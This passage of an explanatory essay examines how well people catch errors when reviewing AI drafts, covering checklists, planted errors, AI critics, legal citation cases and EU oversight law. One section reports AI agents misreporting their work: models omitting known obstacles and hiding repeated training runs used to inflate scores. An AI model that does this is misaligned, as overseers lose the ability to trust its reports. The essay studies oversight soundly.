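Reviewers rejected fewer figures when they had to type the correct value after each rejection. In Lijo's terms, the requirement raised the cost of repair for the reviewer. It also reduced false alarms, so overall accuracy didn't suffer.

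Whether the AI got the first three figures all right or all wrong also made no meaningful difference to how reviewers judged the other seven. The formula depends on people having a reasonable idea of the error rate, and three examples evidently weren't enough to change their estimate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people did adjust, bidding an average of 27 cents to use a tool that had made one error and 21 cents when it had made five. But the bids didn't measure how willing people were to check the tool's work.

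Telling people the error rate had a clearer effect in the experiment with recruiters. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied 181 recruiters and told those with imperfect AI that it was either about 85% or about 75% accurate. They also had practice rounds with feedback and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, as Lijo's formula predicts, but they were also less accurate, which it does not predict. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a score that included the recruiters' confidence. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI.

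Dell'Acqua's own theory can explain the result without assuming that recruiters are irrational, because it treats effort as all or nothing. A recruiter either makes the full effort to work out the answer or follows the AI, and better AI makes following it more attractive. Lijo's AI reviewer followed much the same policy.

The timing of checks also affects how long a task takes. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people supervised an AI through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checking along the way instead of only at the end reduced total time by 13.5%. It saved about 29% when the error came early but made the task slightly slower when the error came late. Each check was quicker because people had to consider only the latest steps, and they had less work to redo. Writers who review their own text as they go get the same advantage.

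### Consultants and a task that AI got wrong

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua and colleagues report an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on developing a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, the AI model in the experiment. Those with AI were about 25% faster and produced better work. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers had chosen this task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The spreadsheet the consultants were given looked complete, but the interview notes that came with it contained details that changed the answer.

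| Consultants on the brand task | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who used AI were faster and more often wrong, which is what Lijo's theory predicts for people who trust AI too much. Their bonuses depended partly on their performance, so they had some reason to do well. Even their wrong recommendations were more coherent than those written without AI, so a manager judging by the quality of the argument would have struggled to spot them.

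Lijo calculates how much time a wrong answer would have to take up to cancel the time AI saved. Consultants with GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes each and were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes saved per additional wrong answer. For those with GPT-4 alone, the figure is 49 minutes. AI was therefore worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time, and few real clients could reverse a mistaken strategy with so little work.

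The experiment can't show whether the consultants misjudged GPT-4 or simply thought a wrong answer in an exercise wouldn't matter much. Either would be a reason to check lightly. To find out which it was, researchers could tell some consultants how often the AI gets this kind of task wrong and raise the stakes for others. If the consultants had trusted GPT-4 too much, those told the error rate should check more, even with the stakes unchanged. The experiment also used only one task, chosen because a 2023 model would fail at it, so the fall in accuracy isn't an estimate for AI-assisted work in general.

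## Ways to make the review of AI drafts more thorough

A review can miss errors because the reviewer doesn't know what the draft should contain, doesn't have the hour it would take to check every figure, or has stopped paying attention by the thirtieth draft of the day. These problems need different remedies, and an organization that picks the wrong one may slow its reviews without catching more errors. For example, more time won't help a reviewer who doesn't know what the draft should contain.

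### Deciding what the draft should contain

The easiest remedy is for the reviewer to write a short list before she opens the draft. She notes what the text should achieve, which facts it must get right and what it can't leave out. If she reads the draft first, she may just list what it already contains. For the patient with the cough, the physician might write, "Phone us this week. 10 mg. Any swelling of the face?" That takes less than a minute and covers the three faults a proofreader could not have found.

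The evidence for giving reviewers lists of questions is indirect. Neshaei and colleagues found that trainee medical assistants wrote deeper reflections after answering specific questions, but the effect shrank within about a week, once the questions were gone. One session doesn't seem to create a habit, so reviewers would probably need a list for every draft.

A list can turn into a form that people click past, especially if a hospital prints the same headings above every message. It also can't include a question that the reviewer doesn't think of. She could ask AI to write the list, but the AI may leave out the most important item. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, break hard questions into parts and pass the parts it was least sure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions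 about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching, but it didn't rise on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the model gave people questions about the topic of a conversation but none about whether someone in it was being deceptive.

Software can also check a draft against a list. Neshaei's tool, Pensée, shows a tick or a cross for each of six things a reflection should contain. The model behind it scored 0.86 out of 1 at recognizing description but only 0.37 at recognizing analysis. A reviewer who trusted the ticks would therefore get the least reliable help with analysis, which takes the most thought.

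A more demanding remedy is to write first and then use AI to polish the text or suggest what it lacks. The writer then forms her middle-range goals as usual, but loses much of the time AI would have saved. Even this may not be enough. The six Boston oncologists had answered the same messages themselves before they edited GPT-4's drafts, yet they kept most of the AI's content. Their task was to make each draft acceptable, which didn't require comparing it with their own reply. A physician who writes first should compare the two versions and explain every difference in the advice.

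### Making claims quicker to check

Reviewers check more when each check takes less time, so a drafting tool should show the source of a claim beside it. It is less obvious how much else the tool should show. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence on each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers tested ten versions of this help, each showing a different selection of the fact-checker's work.

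People who saw the fact-checker's verdict, explanation and confidence score relied on them too much. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better, because this material helped them when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. The researchers gave people only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest and accepted its verdict on the rest of the 1,918. This arrangement got 91.3% of all the sentences right when people had the quotations and 89.3% when they worked unaided, a difference of about 38 sentences. The fact-checker alone got 87.7% right.

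However, the quotations stopped helping as people improved with practice, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. In a real draft, quotations also don't help reviewers find missing content, because there is no claim to attach a source to. A link to an out-of-date note would make a wrong dose look well supported.

When AI revises an earlier draft, an ordinary comparison program can mark every insertion and deletion. The reviewer can then read a few changed lines instead of a page, and see if a warning has been deleted. People who checked an AI's work in stages, considering only the latest steps each time, likewise finished sooner than people who checked it all at the end. The reviewer shouldn't ask a language model what changed, because Litvak cites a test in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions. Marking changes takes almost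 no effort, but it doesn't help with a first draft, and it draws attention away from errors that remain from the previous version.

A tool could also highlight the passages that are most likely to be wrong, but this can miss many errors even when the AI's confidence is a fairly good guide to its accuracy, as it was in Jain's experiment. The fact-checker was wrong about roughly 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 low-confidence sentences. A reviewer who checked only those 280 sentences would have missed more than half of the errors.

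Highlighting hardly helps when it relies on a poorer guide to where the errors are. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. When confidence scores determined whether to accept the model's answer or a person's, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing could have added almost nine points. Highlighting can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but the other sentences may also contain errors.

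### Keeping the reviewer's attention

Airport security software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag to see whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly put an error in a sound draft and add it to a physician's queue. If she approved it, the system would stop the message and show her the error.

The choice of errors determines what such a test measures, so a hospital that plants only wrong doses will learn little about whether its physicians notice missing questions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, offers some useful patterns. One is to change a figure in one place so that it contradicts the same figure elsewhere, such as a 2.25-fold speed-up that becomes 2.5-fold. Another is to strengthen a claim, so that a method that "performs comparably" to earlier ones now "consistently surpasses"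 them. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that AI models quickly found them, so he had to make the test harder by deleting things, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

Planting errors also lets a hospital measure a physician's detection rate, which it can't do in ordinary review because it doesn't know how many errors the drafts contained. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way takes around 80 planted errors, or four months of working days at one a day. The hospital must also count how often she objects to sound drafts, since a physician who rejected everything would score 100%.

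There is some evidence that encountering errors makes people check more. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people use a computer that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. People who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly than those who had not, but still not completely. The effect may be brief, as it seemed to be for the programmers who checked AI-written code. Planted errors would therefore have to be fairly frequent, and they take up time the reviewer could spend on real drafts. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors.

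Returning some of the drafting to people is better supported, though the evidence comes from monitoring machines. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy again used the flight simulator with the automated engine gauges. Partway through, they had some participants do the gauge task by hand for ten minutes, then turned the automation back on. Those participants then detected significantly more automation failures than people whose gauges had stayed automated. A clinic could do the equivalent by withholding the AI draft for every tenth message. Physicians who ignore most drafts already write plenty of replies, but they choose which ones, and they may use the drafts for the routine messages where their attention is weakest.

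A smaller interruption is to have the reviewer write down an answer before seeing the draft. The child's physician would have to type a likely diagnosis, and "diabetes?" would then be on the screen when she read the draft reply about stomach viruses. Jain and colleagues support this idea by citing a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, in which Zana Buçinca and others compared several ways of forcing people to think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a hospital that introduces them should expect complaints and attempts to get around them, such as typing "virus" without thinking.

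The evidence for changing the workload is less direct. People watching the gauges did far better when the automation's reliability kept changing, but nobody would deliberately make a drafting model worse. Planting errors is a safer way to vary what the reviewer sees. The people watching the gauges also did better when they had no other tasks, which supports setting aside an uninterrupted half-hour for messages. However, the programmers missed most of the silent defects even without distractions.

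### A second person

A second reviewer can also catch what the first misses, because people often notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When two people reviewed the same paper, only 3.4% of their points made the same criticism of the same part.

But people also make some of the same mistakes. Jain's participants judged 75.1% of sentences correctly on average, and each sentence had five or six ratings. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote among five people would have been right about 90% of the time, but the actual figure was 80.6%. Presumably some sentences were hard for everyone or led everyone to the same misleading web page.

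Second readers help more if they form their own views before discussing their disagreements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals alone, discuss in pairs where their scores differed, and then revise them. Before the discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time. Afterwards they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements in which they had strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had misread the proposal. Greater agreement doesn't prove better judgement, but correcting a misreading surely helps.

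Adding a second reader roughly doubles the work of a review. It also fails if the second reader sees the first reader's approval and assumes the hard work is done, or if the first reader relaxes because someone else will look later. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. The second reader should therefore get the sources and the unedited draft, and not learn the first reader's verdict until after reaching their own.

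### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that checks a draft for faults, and it is much cheaper than a colleague. The best-known early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT of 2024, found more faults than individual people did. However, Jain and colleagues note that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so recent tests are a better guide to what critics can do.

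AI critics are good at finding errors that someone can point to. The best system in Litvak's test, GPT-5.5, found 71 of 100 planted errors for about 30 cents per paper. Running it again found nothing new, but pooling results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised the total to 91. So a critic should come from a different company than the model that wrote the draft. The commercial service Refine.ink found fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and cost about $50 per paper, but it found more of the errors GPT-5.5 had missed than any other system did.

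The price in dollars doesn't include the time it takes to read the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, of which around seven identified a planted error. Many of the others may have been right, since the papers also had faults that weren't planted, but Litvak didn't check. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes one way to shorten the list. One model looks for objective mistakes, such as miscalculations and contradictions, and a second removes the false alarms from its findings.

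AI reviewers are more alike than human reviewers are. In the study of *Nature* papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 20.9% of the time, while an AI reviewer and a person did so 5.1% of the time. Most of the points that only AI reviewers raised were useful, since the scientists judged 81.8% of them correct. Adding one AI reviewer therefore brings almost as much new perspective as adding another person, but a second AI reviewer adds less.

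People who have received both AI and human reviews describe a similar division. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from AAAI-26, an AI conference that added AI reviews to human ones. Respondents thought the AI reviews were better at identifying technical errors but more likely to overemphasize minor issues. Of the respondents, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. In *Writing With Machines and Peers*, Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025) followed ten graduate students who got feedback from AI and classmates. The students used the AI's comments to meet the marking criteria and make surface edits, and their classmates' comments to develop their ideas.

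Judging whether a draft does the right thing is harder than finding a wrong number. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. Each pair had a plan from a published paper and a copy with a flaw added, typically by changing about 2% of the text. A model got credit only if it chose the sounder plan in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Some of the shortfall may be due to problems with the test, since people who checked a sample of the pairs judged only about 86% of them valid.

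The models' mistakes resemble those of human readers. Models tended to choose a flawed plan when it was more specific or followed common practice. One model identified a plan that leaked information into the experiment, but chose it because it described the leak openly. The order of the plans also affected their choices. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly about 66% of the time, but did so in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. Anyone who asks a critic to compare two drafts should ask again with the order reversed, and distrust an answer that changes.

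The TASTE benchmark tests judgement on questions with no agreed answer. Baig and colleagues took 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which researchers had a clear preference and asked models to predict which proposal the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance. Fable 5 got 69% right on another 74 pairs, in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with researchers.

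The researchers and Fable 5 might both score higher with more effort. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 had done very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. In *TASTE*, when two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. A model that reviewed drafts this way would approve a page that does exactly what the prompt requested, even if the prompt requested the wrong thing.

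Telling an AI critic to be harsh can help it catch more weak work, but it can also make it reject more sound work. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, recognized only 5.4% of weak research proposals under an ordinary prompt. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound proposals it recognized from 100% to 74.4%. Much of the change came from the model objecting more readily, so a reviewer who asks for harsher criticism should expect to dismiss more false alarms.

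Reviewers also have to judge whether a critic's comments are right. In Xu's experiment, people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right but did not improve significantly when the suggestions were wrong, so they benefited mostly by adopting good suggestions rather than by catching bad ones.

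*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and the reviewers checked each case against a set of requirements. Those with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone. They caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations. The separate requirements may have helped by giving reviewers something specific to compare each recommendation with.

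### Training, warnings and labels

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Later results suggest that some kinds of training help, but that general warnings don't. The most common remedy, an annual course that tells staff to be careful with AI, is therefore probably close to useless.

The programmers caught more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed, although practice may explain some of the gain and they still overlooked almost half. This is consistent with Wallace and Hayes's eight-minute lesson on what experienced revisers do, which also taught people what to look for. Telling reviewers to "be vigilant" gives them nothing new to compare the draft against. A good training session for physicians would therefore show them errors they had missed, each with the question that would have exposed it.

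Telling reviewers that AI wrote the draft is an even weaker remedy. The programmers already knew that AI had written their code. When Hazra and colleagues told people that AI had written the abstracts they were editing, people edited them slightly less, and the more educated editors shifted from restructuring sentences to replacing words. Honesty may be a good reason to label AI text, but a label on every draft can't help a reviewer decide which drafts or sentences to doubt.

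### Fifteen minutes with one briefing

Suppose the transport official has 15 minutes to review a model's one-page draft on the night buses before it goes to the deputy mayor. In that time she can write a list, check the important claims against their sources and use an AI critic, in that order. She doesn't have time to plant errors or arrange for a colleague to read the page.

| Minutes | What she does | Faults she is most likely to find |
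|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Keeps the draft closed and lists its purpose, key facts and required content | None yet |
| 4–6 | Reads the whole draft once against the list, without editing | Wrong purpose, missing content |
| 6–11 | Checks the claims that support the recommendation in the original documents | Wrong or misleading facts |
| 11–13 | Reads the AI critic's comments | Contradictions, and points missing from her list |
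| 13–15 | Corrects the page, changes the recommendation or holds the page back | Mistakes in her own corrections |

Before she starts the clock, she gives the draft and the three documents to a model from another company. She asks it which claims the documents don't support and what the deputy mayor would still need to know. She leaves its answer unread for now, so its list doesn't replace hers.

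Lijo's formula suggests that the list needs to help only a little to justify spending over a quarter of the time on it without looking at the draft. Suppose she needs five minutes on average to find an error, and would never find 30% of errors because she has no standard that exposes them. Fifteen minutes of checking would then catch about 67% of all errors. If she spends four minutes on the list, the remaining 11 minutes catch 89% of the errors she is able to find. She catches more errors overall as long as the list raises the share she is able to find from 70% to at least 75%.

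Her list for this page might read: "Decision due Friday. Is ridership up on the same months last year? $6 a trip, compared with what? What does the bus company want in return?" When she reads the draft, she sees that it recommends renewal and gives the 12% rise but doesn't answer either of the first two questions.

She then has five minutes to check facts, enough for about three claims. She chooses the 12% rise, the $6 cost and the condition in the bus company's letter, because a mistake in any of them could change the decision. The 12% matches the ridership report, which also shows that the trial began in January, so the figure is correct but misleading. She recalculates the cost from the budget instead of searching the file for "$6". She doesn't check the route numbers and accepts that one of them may be wrong.

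She reads the critic's 14 comments, skipping those about style and looking for any that would change the recommendation. In one, the critic says the contract's notice period ends before the deputy mayor's next meeting, which she hadn't considered. She checks this against the contract terms in the letter before adding it.

She can't find the price of taxi vouchers in the two minutes she has left, but she can write that the comparison is missing, warn that the rise may be seasonal and recommend a six-month extension. She then rereads those new sentences, since nobody else has checked them. If the ridership and cost figures had both been wrong, she would have done better to abandon the draft and send the deputy mayor three sentences of her own.

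## When a human's approval counts as oversight

The deputy mayor can't tell how the official spent her 15 minutes. The page looks the same, with the official's name on it, whether she compared it with the ridership report or skimmed it. Hospitals, courts and regulators have the same problem when they rely on someone's approval of an AI draft. Because they don't see the review itself, they need another reason to believe that it would have stopped a serious error.

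### What an oversight check needs

| Requirement | What it means for a physician who approves drafted replies |
|---|---|
| A useful detection rate | She catches a large share of the errors that could hurt patients |
| Information from outside the draft | She has the patient's message and record, and her own view of the case |
| Authority to reject | She can discard a draft without asking anyone's permission |
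| Time | Her schedule includes the minutes that checking takes |
| A record of performance | The hospital knows how many known errors she has caught, and how often she has objected to sound drafts |

Of these, only detection stops errors. Information, authority and time make a good detection rate possible but don't guarantee it. The physicians in Biro's study had the patients' messages and could rewrite any draft, but each error still got past most of them. A hospital can learn its detection rate from the record.

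Authority and time are hard to separate in practice. A physician may be free to reject any draft, but if she then has to write the reply herself with thirty messages waiting, she has a strong reason to find the draft acceptable.

### Errors left after review

The detection rate a reviewer needs depends on how often the drafts are wrong. Let q again be the share of drafts with serious errors, and let d be the share of those drafts that the reviewer detects and corrects. The share of all drafts that still contain a serious error after review is then q(1 − d).

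Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 drafted replies a month, 4% of the drafts contain a serious error, and its physicians catch 30% of those errors. Then 40 drafts are faulty, the physicians correct 12, and 28 patients receive a reply with a serious error. To bring that down to one patient a month, the physicians would have to catch 97.5% of the errors. If the model made serious errors in only 1% of its drafts, ten patients a month would receive a faulty reply without any review.

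The formula assumes that a faulty draft contains one serious error and that reviewers don't add any of their own. A single detection rate can also mislead. Suppose that 30 of the 40 errors are misspelled drug names and the other ten are missing questions about dangerous symptoms. If the physicians catch 90% of the misspellings and 10% of the missing questions, they correct 28 of the 40 errors, or 70%, but nine of the ten most dangerous errors still reach patients. A hospital therefore needs to know the detection rate for the errors it most wants to stop.

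### 150 reports without an edit

Most organizations know neither q nor d. They have a log of approvals and perhaps of edits. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) collected a similar log for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a study of AI auditing, in which people test an AI system to find out how it fails. In the study, 71 students at an American university looked for failures in an AI shopping assistant and reported what they found, working for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it.

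When students had AI help, one model flagged possible failures after each conversation and another drafted a report of three or four sentences. The draft covered what the student asked, how the shopping assistant replied, what kind of failure this was and what the assistant should have done. Students could read the draft beside the conversation and change anything in it before submitting it.

Students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports without editing a word. The median report was 52 words long with AI help and 16 words without it. One student felt more connected to the reports they had written alone, and said of the AI-assisted work, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

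This doesn't prove that the students approved the reports unread. A person can read 52 words in about 15 seconds, and the students had just taken part in the conversations, so they could check much of the text from memory. Although they hardly ever changed the text, they made some judgements of their own about severity. In 53 of the 275 exchanges where the first model had flagged a failure, the student recorded a different level of severity from the model's.

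There are also reasons to suspect that the students reviewed the drafts lightly. The researchers had asked them to find as many failures as they could, so time spent on a report left less time for the search. Some students complained that the first model flagged harmless conversations, and the drafts relied on its analysis. Yet the students' entries for the type of failure matched the model's in 264 of the 275 flagged exchanges.

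The number of edits can't answer the question. Suppose each of the ten edits corrected an error. If only ten drafts were faulty, the students caught every error. If 40 were faulty, they caught a quarter and submitted 30 faulty reports. The log is the same in both cases because we can infer only the product of q and d from the corrections. An organization that sees few edits must therefore assume a high detection rate to conclude that the drafts were good, or a high error rate to conclude that the reviewers were careless.

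Reading times would help a little. Nobody reads 52 words in two seconds, so a two-second approval almost proves that the reviewer didn't read the draft. A two-minute approval proves much less, because the reviewer may have had nothing to compare the draft with, or may have been doing something else. Only drafts with known errors can show whether reviewers who approve without editing have checked the text.

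### When AI reports on its own work

The students had at least been present for what they reported. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, also report on what they did, and the person who approves the report may have seen none of the work.

These reports can leave out information the reader needs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the company's two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models were aware of the obstacles, which are described as "known obstacles" in the summary of test results discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2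 System Card* (2026) discusses the behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". Whether or not "deception" is the right word, an accidental omission would leave the reader with the same problem.

The research group Epoch AI found something similar when it tested whether AI could do original research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared the results with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains, and Fable 5 achieved almost none.

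Both write-ups made the results look better than this. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method get a good score by luck. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. The problem was mostly what the write-ups left out, and Owen and Bye don't allege direct falsehoods in either one.

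Suppose a method does nothing, and its score varies by chance from run to run in a bell curve. If the agent runs it ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true one. The reviewer sees only this score, which looks like a modest success, while someone who had done the runs herself would know about the other nine.

Missing content is therefore harder to find in an agent's report than in a reply to a patient. A physician can notice that a draft omits the question about swelling because she knows about lisinopril, but no expertise would tell her that an agent had tried and failed to open a file. Suppose the transport official has an agent research the night buses instead of giving it three documents. The agent looks for last year's ridership, can't find it, and writes the page from the trial months alone. The official reads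 that ridership rose by 12%. If she had done the search herself, she would know that the comparison with last year was missing because the file was missing, and she would know whom to call.

Human review can work here. Epoch AI's researchers discovered what the models had left out, but they were experts and had the transcripts of the models' work as well as the write-ups. In a later test, GPT-6 Astra based its method on the human paper, which it had probably seen in training, without acknowledging it. The researchers could tell partly because Astra had searched the starting code for the name of the paper's method. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, and that much work undercuts the reason for using AI.

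A reviewer of an agent's report needs information from outside the draft, including a record of the work that doesn't depend on the agent's summary. If the agent did ten training runs but reported only one, a list of runs recorded by the computer that ran them would show all ten, and the reviewer could notice the difference without reading a whole transcript.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

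Courts relied on people's approval of documents long before language models existed. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, which the court doesn't supervise.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a filing, which cited court decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca told the judge that he had read it for flow and to make sure there were no large grammatical errors. He hadn't looked up the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

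LoDuca had the authority to refuse, and anyone with a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two. He reviewed the document, but only for its wording. That kind of review doesn't catch a fabricated decision with a plausible name and a correctly formatted citation.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who built a brief from it without knowing that AI had been used. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, apparently because each group assumed the other had. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, was persuaded by some of the cited decisions, looked them up, and found that they didn't exist. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers sent a new version that removed those two but kept other false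 citations. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has collected hundreds of decisions about fabricated material in court filings. These cases show that a signature doesn't always stop a serious error, but they can't show how often it does, because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers remove before filing. Opposing lawyers and judges also have legal databases and a reason to check citations, so they often catch false ones that the signer missed. Most users of AI drafts don't have this second check, and a patient who receives a wrong reply usually doesn't either.

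### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many that help employers choose job applicants or help public bodies decide who qualifies for benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

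These provisions cover authority well and information fairly well, and "support" could include time. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires an organization to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak substitute, since general warnings seem to do little. An employer could train its staff and give them a button for rejecting the AI's recommendations without finding out whether they can tell good ones from bad.

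Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition on security cameras. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

For written text, Article 50 may matter more. It requires organizations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI produced it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The article doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so on the wording alone, reading for flow and grammar might qualify.

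Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether the article already binds an organization therefore depends on whether that amendment has been adopted and on the kind of system the organization uses.

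### A hundred prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that physicians will review the system's decisions in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes two other pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, that the state added at about the same time.

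In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for the company for 12 months but explicitly doesn't endorse or approve the company's use of AI. News reports nonetheless call this a state approval. Patients who suffer physical harm largely keep their right to sue under laws that the agreement doesn't waive. The state thus leaves much of the assurance to the company's safety plan, including the physicians' reviews.

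Only the first stage is an oversight check in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which a physician sees the prescription before it takes effect. In the second stage, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician notices the error. That review can still limit the harm and reveal patterns, and a weekly sample can show whether the system is getting worse, but neither can stop most individual errors in time.

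The first 100 patients also provide evidence about whether it is safe to loosen the review. Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with any of those prescriptions. If they never miss an error, the earlier calculation for clean audits gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of prescriptions are faulty. If a share q of prescriptions are faulty and the physicians catch only a share d of the errors, the chance of 100 clean reviews is (1 − qd)^100. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound of q = 2.95%/d, which rises as the detection rate falls.

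The detection rates in this table are illustrative. None of them comes from the Utah pilot.

| Assumed detection rate | Error rate that 100 clean reviews can rule out (95% confidence) | Chance of 100 clean reviews if 5% of prescriptions are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 80% | Above 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 50% | Above 5.9% | 8% |
| 30% | Above 9.8% | 22% |

If the physicians caught 30% of errors, they would need about 337 clean reviews to get the assurance that a perfect reviewer gets from 100. A system that made errors in 5% of prescriptions would have more than a one-in-five chance of a spotless record over 100 reviews. If the physicians approved everything unread, a spotless record would be no evidence of the system's accuracy, because they would never record an error.

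Physicians who specialize in one common condition and a few treatments may catch far more than 30% of errors. Their rate will depend partly on what they see. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. A physician who sees the patient's own answers can notice that nobody asked about pregnancy, while one who sees only a summary and a recommended cream may assume that somebody did. If all 500 reviews in the second stage were clean, they would rule out an error rate above about 2%, even if reviewers caught only 30% of errors.

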